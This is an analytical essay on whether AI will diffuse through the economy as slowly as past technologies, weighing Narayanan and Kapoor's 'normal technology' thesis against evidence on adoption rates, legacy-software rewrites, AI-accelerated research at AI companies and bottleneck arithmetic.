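To show how safety limits the spread of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors already suspected.

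From this and similar cases, they argue that safety concerns slow diffusion wherever mistakes are serious. They also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The list is good evidence of delay, but the sepsis tool is an odd example of it. The 2021 study that exposed the tool's failures called it "widely implemented" in its title, so many hospitals had bought it before they had good evidence that it worked. The case shows why such tools need slow testing, but also that buyers don't always wait for it.

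Self-driving cars show the limit on products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driving software also improves with practice, but it has to practise on roads, and a company can't safely put thousands of cars on the road until a few have done well. If a company can multiply its fleet by ten every two years, going from 10 cars to a million takes ten years, however fast its computers are. The real process took more than two decades.

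This limit applies more to developing driving software than to copying it. Each person has to learn to drive separately, but a company can install working software in all its cars at once. A long development period is therefore weak evidence that the technology will spread slowly afterwards, although building cars, getting permits and setting up depots still take time.

Law shows why a model's test results are a poor guide to its usefulness. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which suits a language model, and has little to do with advising a client. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test because each answer is right or wrong. Preparing a court filing is much harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating that work would change the profession far more. Jotwell,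 a site where legal scholars review recent work, applies the stages to law: someone builds a language model, someone else turns it into a research tool, and then law firms have to adopt it.

Adoption by law firms may not bring much benefit either. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition in legal services can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, the judge has more to read and neither side is better off.

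### Which limits lie outside the model

The fourth premise is the most important and the least secure. Some limits are plainly outside the model. A more capable system can't abolish a rule that a doctor must sign a prescription, or make patients in a drug trial recover sooner. But Narayanan and Kapoor also count unreliability among the barriers, and that is largely a property of the AI system itself.

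Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 61 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed about 95 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in the model could therefore make a useless product useful fairly suddenly. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

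How long people take to learn to use AI depends partly on the product, since one that needs less skill is quicker to learn. Laws can also speed adoption or slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce grow. Clear federal rules for small drones had a similar effect in 2016. The outside limits are real, but the history of electricity can't establish that they will last as long for AI.

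### Diffusion, national power and use-centred history

Part of the framework comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on diffusion to his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor cite his finding that countries differ greatly in their ability to spread innovations through their economies, and that this greatly affects their growth and power. On this view, a country could build the best AI models and still gain less than a rival whose ordinary firms used AI better.

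Edgerton similarly argued that a country's inventiveness need not determine its growth. Like use-centred historians, Narayanan and Kapoor also separate deployment from use. They observe that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, a point close to Edgerton's test of comparing a technology with the best alternative.

The two approaches differ about what to expect. Edgerton doubts the standard list of general-purpose technologies, while Narayanan and Kapoor accept it and add AI. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, and they place their expectations for its effect on labour at the aggressive end of the range among economists. This puts them nearer to Paul David, who argued that the effects of the famous technologies came late but didn't question their size. A use-centred historian could accept all four premises and still think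 that AI will matter less than, say, better electricity grids.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) focuses more on how people use technology. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, thinks people have so far adopted generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. Early adopters show others what is possible, most people wait until the benefits are obvious, and people stop using whatever doesn't work. He has no doubt that AI is useful for historical research. But his account describes how people decide whether to adopt a technology, and it would fit one with small or large effects.

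### Electricity, mobile phones and hybrid corn

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for the usual patterns of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is reasonable, but those patterns include very different speeds. Mobile phones, for example, reached the average country much sooner after their invention than telephones did.

The table shows how much the choice matters. It gives the time when AI would assist with a quarter of American working hours if it spread at the pace of various earlier technologies. AI now assists with about 6.3 per cent of those hours, and the calculation assumes that its use follows a logistic curve and eventually levels off at half of them.

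| Technology | Years from 10 to 90% of its ceiling | Years until AI assists with a quarter of working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | about 29 | 13 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | 11 |
| Hybrid corn, at its slowest | 12 | 5 |
| Household electrical goods of about 1980 | 7 | 3 |
| Hybrid corn, at its fastest | 4 | 2 |

AI's own record is a better guide than any of these earlier technologies. The share of working hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If growth continues along the same kind of curve, AI will assist with a quarter of working hours in about seven years, a pace between those of diesel locomotives and hybrid corn. The estimate falls to six years if AI can eventually assist with all working hours, and rises to ten if the limit is 30 per cent. These estimates are rough because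 they rest on only two survey readings, but they suggest that electricity spread too slowly to be a good guide to AI *use*.

Electricity may still be a good guide to *productivity*. Factories had plenty of motors before they reorganised, and firms can likewise use chatbots without having reorganised. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Instagram reached a million users in two and a half months in 2010, and that the social network Threads at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but became "something of a dud". Sign-ups, hours of use and output can each follow a different curve, so a forecaster needs a different reference class for each.

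Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to computers and the internet as well as electricity, so they probably didn't choose electricity only because it spread slowly. But all three are general-purpose technologies that succeeded, and their largest gains required firms to reorganise. They leave out cases like the mechanical cotton picker, which displaced hired labour across the American South in about fifteen years. The cotton picker is a closer comparison than factory electrification for tasks that a firm can hand over to AI without changing much else.

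### Whether the thesis can fail

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they agree that it is a very weak claim. They add that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, just as a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to it.

The guide defines the core of the thesis as the causal account that AI capabilities affect society through a long chain of steps, most of which people can influence. Almost nothing could refute that account. The forecast that the steps will take decades is a much stronger claim that could easily be wrong, and it can't be defended by pointing out that the causal account is obvious.

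The advice about breakthroughs is also too strong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that sufficiently capable AI would overcome the outside limits quickly, and a breakthrough raises their estimate that such AI will arrive this decade from 30 to 60 per cent. Their probability of rapid economic change should then double, from 6 to 12 per cent. It should stay the same only if they are certain that capability makes no difference to the limits.

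Narayanan and Kapoor name some conditions for giving up the thesis. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This is a useful test because it is about a product, but a company could not pass it just by selling such an assistant. The assistant would have to work reliably for an ordinary user without any setup.

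The guide adds that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the published version of a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

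### Predictions about forecasting and persuasion

The original essay predicts that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. It also predicts that AI won't be meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the best possible performance in both areas.

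The forecasting argument is easiest to see with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the best possible forecast for a candidate's victory, given everything anyone could know beforehand, is 70 per cent. That forecast scores 0.21 on average, because the outcome is uncertain. A team that says 60 per cent scores 0.22 on average, so even a perfect AI could improve on it by only 0.01.

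This prediction assumes that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that nothing in human evolution gives reason to expect this. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained people with modern tools, not human biology, and that the limit moves as data improve. The reply is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If AI discovers better forecasting methods and people learn them, human scores improve too, and AI may never get far ahead.

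The record of expert forecasters is mixed evidence. In the 2022 tournament, their median forecast was no better than extending a trend. Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as a sign that simple tools capture most of what is predictable, but it could equally mean that the forecasters had a lot of room to improve. The result is also less relevant because most of the questions weren't about elections.

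Persuasion is even harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some experiments only ask people whether they believe a claim after talking to an AI, when they risk nothing by saying yes. Another experiment asked participants to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. In a proper test, researchers would have to try to get people persuaded to do themselves real harm, which few ethics committees would allow.

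Even if both predictions are right, they matter less to the economic argument than they seem to, because a machine can replace a trained team without outperforming it. Machine-made forecasts and sales pitches that are almost as good as the team's and cost a few pence each could spread very widely.

### Agreement with the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and describes AI automating AI research and soon surpassing people at everything. In November 2025, three of its authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement published by Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if someone develops and deploys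 strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

This agreement makes current economic data less useful as a test. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay, welcome his agreement about jobs. He bases it on average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment even in occupations that seemed vulnerable. But *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would spread gradually at this stage. Ordinary figures in 2026 are therefore evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but little evidence against predictions of an abrupt change in the 2030s.

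The two groups shared some forecasts about capability. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at times to book a flight in 2029. They also expected AI to remain unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, makes the last forecast look too cautious, although a mathematician was involved. *AI 2027* had agreed "only barely" with such a slow timetable, so the result should be less surprising from its perspective.

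*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it would need long experience of real workplaces, just as driving software needed experience of real roads, and that much of what organisations know is unwritten or private. In reply, theahura argues that companies can pay people to record themselves doing a job and train AI on the recordings. This could work for tasks that are much the same everywhere. It is less promising when the right action depends on knowing a particular client, or when its results take years to appear.

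theahura adds that if AI can do everything better than people, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will remain. It isn't one, because people could still do the work at which they are comparatively best, as Herbert Simon argued in the 1960s, though nothing guarantees that the work would pay well. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

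## Where AI may depart from the historical pattern

The forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy assumes that AI resembles electricity and computers in the ways that made them slow to do so. There are four main reasons to doubt this. AI runs on networks and devices that people already have. It can help replace the old systems that hold it back. It may take over the work of the people who would otherwise have to reorganise firms around it, and it may speed up invention itself. Each would remove one cause of past delays but leave others in place.

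### Devices people already own

In 1920, only a large American farm had enough work to justify buying or hiring a tractor. This minimum size held back the tractor's spread, but it hardly applies to AI, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot within minutes and a one-person business can rent the same model as a bank.

The equipment is still necessary, but suppliers, rather than users, have to install it. Similarly, when factories began buying electricity from power companies instead of generating their own, motors became easier to adopt, but the companies had to build power stations. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030. The increase is roughly the output of 67 large nuclear reactors, though not all of it is for AI. Chip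 factories are also slow to build. TSMC began work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

Asking AI a few questions a day takes very little of this equipment, but heavy use takes a great deal. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. If 1 per cent of American workers, about 1.6 million people, used AI as heavily, the bill would be $960 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of GDP. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and prices tend to fall, so this is not a forecast. But it shows why hundreds of millions of people could start using AI before there was enough capacity for them all to use it heavily.

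People could use AI on devices they already owned, which helps explain why it reached so many of them so quickly. This is a much weaker reason to expect firms to depend on AI soon, because owning a phone does not shorten the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from electric motors.

### Rewriting old software

Old software persists partly because replacing it is expensive. In 2026 AI made one part of that job dramatically cheaper.

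Bun is a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes caused by memory errors, many of a kind that the programming language Rust detects before a program runs. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in another language, Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to convert it to Rust, with no time for other improvements. He did it in 11 days with Anthropic's Claude.

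Sumner began with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one AI agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and some interfered with each other's work until Sumner restricted the commands they could run. At first none of the new code worked. The agents then fixed the errors that stopped it from compiling and went through Bun's tests until they passed.

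Those tests made about a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers this the crucial condition for the rewrite. Sumner also kept the job narrow by copying Bun's existing design as closely as possible. He put off reducing the "unsafe" sections, where Rust's compiler doesn't make all its usual checks. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was demonstrating his employer's product, but there is little doubt about the size of the program or the speed of the work.

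Another rewrite shows how much the result depends on the tests. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used AI to translate a 648,000-line coding agent from Rust into Python, guided by its scores on public benchmarks. The Python version has only 41,000 lines. Python is more compact than Rust, but hardly sixteen times more compact, so the new version must rely on outside libraries or do without much of the original code. That may be acceptable for a coding agent, but a bank couldn't discard nine-tenths of its code just because the rest passed a benchmark, since some of the discarded code might calculate interest on decades-old mortgages.

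Banks and governments also have to move live data and customers. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system. The data arrived intact, but the system immediately began to fail, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. The failures affected all its branches and many of its 5.2 million customers, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. The Authority and other regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. Writing the code faster would have done little to prevent the failures, and might have encouraged the bank to switch even sooner.

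AI can also help with testing. A bank can feed years of recorded transactions through the old and new programs and compare the results, and AI agents can write the comparisons and investigate the differences. This would give the bank something like Bun's test suite. The method works best for calculations that depend only on recorded inputs, and less well where the program exchanges messages with other banks, whose responses would change if the new program behaved differently. Some old systems also depend on old equipment, so the FAA would still have to install its new displays even if AI rewrote all its software.

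AI could prolong the life of old software. Agencies worry about COBOL partly because the people who understand it are retiring, and an AI that can explain and repair the code makes it cheaper to keep. AI may therefore be reducing both costs in the replacement rule, the cost of keeping an old system and the cost of replacing it.

Sumner writes that a project's choice of programming language was until recently "a one-way decision", but this is no longer true for well-tested software. AI rewrites reduce the work of writing a replacement, which is one reason old software persists. People must still test the replacement, move users onto it and take the blame if it fails.

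### Workers, managers and new firms

AI might be able to redesign work around itself, at least in offices, which the electric motor could not do in factories. That would undercut the argument that gains must wait for reorganisation. In the J-curve example, the firm took 10 of its 100 workers off production to redesign its procedures. If AI did four-fifths of that redesign, the firm would need to take only 2 workers off production, and its output would fall to 98 instead of 90.

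The companies that develop AI are a good place to look for such a change, because they have the best models and very willing users. OpenAI estimates, according to The Rundown AI, that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from better models.

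An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and starting the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. At a 46 per cent success rate, the researcher saves an average of 83 minutes of work and spends 20, a net gain of about an hour. But this requires a researcher who can tell success from failure, so at this level of reliability AI replaces hours of work more readily than it replaces the person.

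Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggested that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that the figure for real work would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI, or 1/133 of the extrapolated figure, and about 9 minutes at Google.

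The contrast is partly misleading. Researchers sometimes give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and they have little reason to record the easy ones carefully. Bun's conversion was far longer than 12 minutes, and it worked because Sumner had divided it into small steps with a test for each. Still, most reorganisation looks more like the work Naam describes than like Bun's conversion. A hospital, for example, does not have a million checks to show whether it has reorganised its wards properly.

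Reorganising also takes authority and consent. AI might have drafted AT&T's plans for new directories, accounts and telephones, but the company would still have had to persuade its callers to dial. Even at OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

A new firm avoids some of these difficulties because it has nothing to reorganise. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, an established firm may stay at a cost of 85 because automating only one task would raise its cost to 90. A new firm can automate both tasks from the start, operate at a cost of 65, and undercut the established firm.

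In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (2006), Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that virtually all of the sector's productivity growth came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Many of the new shops belonged to large national chains, however, so new establishments mattered more than new companies. A large bank could likewise set up an AI-based subsidiary instead of waiting for a start-up to displace it.

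Newcomers also need time to grow. Suppose AI-based firms have 1 per cent of an industry's sales. If their sales double every year relative to those of their older rivals, they will have half the market in a little under seven years. With relative growth of 30 per cent a year, it will take more than seventeen. They would grow fastest where customers can switch easily and the product is mostly software, and more slowly in fields such as hospital care, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and patients who trust it.

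In industries that are easy to enter, new firms could therefore remove the delay caused by old habits and half-finished automation. New firms were already doing this before AI, so their entry is more a reason to expect the faster end of the historical range than to abandon that range.

### Growth when machines do the research

A technology that speeds up invention could have much larger effects than one that only makes existing work cheaper, because in economists' standard models, long-run growth comes from new ideas, and new ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, which it can't do forever if only people do research.

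*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models the automation of tasks. If AI automates only the production of goods, growth may stay ordinary even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100 per cent. The automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on whatever remains hard to improve, which is the Baumol effect again. But if AI can do all the tasks involved in producing ideas, growth in the model can then accelerate without limit, because more output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output further.

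Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) connected this loop with long-run economic history. For thousands of years a richer world could feed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth tended to speed up. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can turn profits into more AI workers much more directly than a society can turn wealth into more people. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy in under three years, compared with more than twenty years at the recent rate of about 3 per cent.

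Davidson's argument also concerns the choice of reference class. Growth looks steady over the past 150 years, but over the past 10,000 it appears to have accelerated several times. Neither choice of period is obviously wrong, though figures for the ancient economy are little better than informed guesses.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines the arguments for and against expecting such growth. One of the main arguments for it is that AI workers could multiply quickly. Suppose the equipment for one AI worker costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year after expenses. If its owners reinvest everything, the number of AI workers grows by 50 per cent a year, whereas the human population has never grown by much more than 2 per cent a year. The earnings would fall as AI workers became plentiful, unless new ideas kept raising what each could produce.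 Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be confident of it. They leave open how strictly governments would regulate AI and whether physical limits on production would hold back growth.

### Can software improve itself on the same chips?

A narrower version of the loop needs no new factories at all. AI systems would do the research that makes AI software more efficient, and the improved software would then do more research on the same chips. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate this:

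*r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs*

If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research, and if r is below 1 it slows down. A simple case shows why. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do. When r is 2, each new doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much research as the last, so it takes less time. If the first takes six months, the next takes a little over four, then three, and in the model the whole infinite series is over in less than two years. When r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. The first four doublings take seven and a half years. (This assumes that extra AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, which is generous to the explosion.)

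Estimates of r may be too high because some algorithms work much better at large scale. A company might discover a method, train a larger model with it, and credit the method with a gain that came partly from the extra computing power. That part of the gain wouldn't occur if the company's chips were fixed. In Davidson's hypothetical example, new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones when tested on a larger model, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the original scale. Using the lower figure reduces r by about a quarter. If research inputs had tripled over the same year, r would fall from 1.1 to 0.8, below the 1 needed for an explosion. Davidson thinks the real error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much. He rightly asks them to publish the data, since outsiders can't currently tell whether r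 is above or below 1.

### The evidence from AI companies in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published part of its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the *loss* of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. A summary, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. On the usual scale, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the mathematics model.

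METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that pretraining loss for OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Two straight lines fitted to the results show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI wrote in its post that AI might bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

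The measured rate of improvement depends a good deal on the period chosen. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 took roughly three and a half years. That averages about 0.04 a year, which is about twice the rate METR found for the earlier period rather than seven times.

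gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the online forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, according to this account, and when it solved the problem it applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. METR's data can't rule this out. The test also has technical weaknesses, including a small sample of text and a possible distortion from changes in how the models divide text into pieces. And Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

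METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct test. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as reported by The Rundown AI, is that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, the models would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without the help.

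Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

This result also has a serious rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that its pseudonymous author has continued to update, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length and AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, so both companies may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at different times. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 but thinks AI became the main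 cause afterwards. A further acceleration in 2027, with no new training method to explain it, would be much better evidence for METR's view. If the pace levels off at about twice the old rate, nostalgebraist's explanation will look stronger.

### Bottleneck arithmetic

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI said its AI agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. By October, the agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per day. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because research has many potential bottlenecks, steps that limit total output however fast the others become.

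Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. If AI does the 80 hours' work instantly, the project still takes 20 hours, which is 5 times faster, and no further improvement in those tasks can help. In general:

*Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)*

Here s is the share of the work that gets faster and k is how many times faster it gets. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

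Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, measured by human working time. The estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings. By the formula, even if that work had become instantaneous, the whole would have been only 1.35 times faster. For AI to explain most of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it must also have sped up much of the work that people still led, or changed how they did it.

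The main weakness of the bottleneck argument is that its formula assumes every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but people can change how they work. A researcher who used to spend a week choosing the most promising of ten experiments may now run all ten, because writing the code takes almost no time. Choosing well, which was the slow step, then matters less. When people can replace a slow task with a fast one in this way, the speed-up can exceed the formula's limit.

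### When AI can automate the bottleneck

A bottleneck also attracts effort. In the example, the 20 slow hours were a fifth of the original project but are 71 per cent of the faster one, so anyone trying to speed it up further will concentrate on them. If AI makes half of that work ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours instead of 28. If all of that work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 10 hours. Engineers dealt with the tractor's limitations in the same way.

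Checking is a bottleneck of this kind, and AI is already removing it in some fields. OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematics on 6 October 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean can do most of this checking for mathematical proofs. Sumner's tests checked Bun in a similar way, though less conclusively. The bottleneck is much harder for AI to remove where the only check is to wait and see what happens, as with a new management structure or a school curriculum.

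Computing power may be the most important bottleneck in AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers and no more chips, each would have a tenth as much computing power for experiments. Better software can get more out of the same chips, and AI researchers may find ways to learn more from small experiments. If they can't, the feedback loop of AI improving AI will depend on new factories, which it was supposed to do without. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year, but that is a short period, and the company can also buy more chips during it.

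Faster research would shorten the wait for the next version of a technology. In the case of steam, decades passed between Watt's engine and one that used much less coal. Faster research wouldn't by itself shorten the time people take to adopt the new version, or the safety tests the law requires. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test in patients. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to 6.4. But AI could also find ten times as many promising drugs, and hospitals could test them at the same time if they had enough patients and doctors. The first of these drugs would still take more than six years to arrive, but after that ten times as many could arrive each year.

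## Which AI forecasts the history counts against

The history of technology gives good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will change a whole economy within a few years, but almost no reason to doubt forecasts that a model will soon be able to do a particular task.

| What the forecast predicts | What happened in the past | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| A capability milestone | Engineers kept improving technologies that few people used yet | None |
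| Number of users | Cheap products that ran on existing equipment spread quickly | Little or none |
| Productivity or GDP | Gains waited for heavy use and reorganisation | A later date, and a smaller gain if people use AI for only some of the tasks it can do |
| Job losses by a date | Employers could replace hired labour faster than machinery, but most jobs combine several tasks | A later date, and a smaller rise in unemployment |
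| Obsolescence of a tool or profession | Old methods survived in niches or alongside new ones | A later date, and often only partial replacement |
| Rapid transformation of the whole economy | Slow steps limited the total, however fast the others became | A lower probability, unless AI also speeds up the slow steps |

A forecast that overstates a technology's effect needs a different correction from one that expects the effect too soon. A 1960 forecast that supersonic airliners would remake the world needed to be smaller, because more time would not have made it true. A 1900 forecast that electric motors would transform factory productivity only needed a later date.

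Early results often can't show whether a forecast was wrong about the speed of adoption or the size of the gain. Suppose a forecaster promises a 6 per cent gain and statisticians find 1.5 per cent. Perhaps only a quarter of the eventual users have adopted the technology and the rest of the gain is still to come, or perhaps everyone has adopted it and it is worth a quarter of what the forecaster thought. Only figures on adoption can distinguish the two cases.

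### From a capability date to an economic effect

To turn a capability date into an impact forecast, a forecaster needs three more estimates:

*Gain so far = share of output affected × cost saving × share of full adoption*

If AI could cut costs by 30 per cent on tasks worth 20 per cent of output, the gain would be 6 per cent at full adoption and 1.5 per cent at one-quarter adoption.

Estimating when the gain will arrive also requires a diffusion curve. Suppose the capability arrives at the start of 2028, with use at 1 per cent of its eventual level. On a logistic curve with a growth parameter of 0.4, adoption reaches a quarter of that level in late 2036. With a parameter of 0.15, roughly the pace at which electric motors spread through American factories, it reaches a quarter in 2051.

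Slower adoption lowers the technology's peak contribution to annual growth but doesn't change the final 6 per cent. The peak comes when half of the eventual users have the technology. It is about 0.6 percentage points in 2039 at the faster pace, and about 0.2 points in 2058 at the slower pace.

The calculation assumes that AI won't improve, but it will. If better models doubled the affected share of output by 2036, the gain at a quarter of full adoption would be 3 per cent.

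Two forecasts collected in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) differ mainly in how much of the work exposed to AI they assume will use it. In 2023 the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that their work makes up 60 per cent of the economy, which gives a gain of 18 per cent over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group, assumes that AI could affect 40 per cent of GDP, that using it will be profitable for 23 per cent of the exposed tasks, and that labour savings will eventually reach 40 per cent. Multiplying these gives a gain of 3.7 per cent, which matches the group's forecast for 2075, though its full model is more detailed. The group forecasts a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035.

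The two forecasts assume fairly similar savings. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from the share of the economy where people use AI, which is 60 per cent in one and about 9 per cent in the other. The history of adoption helps estimate that share because it shows how often people leave a technology unused even where it would work.
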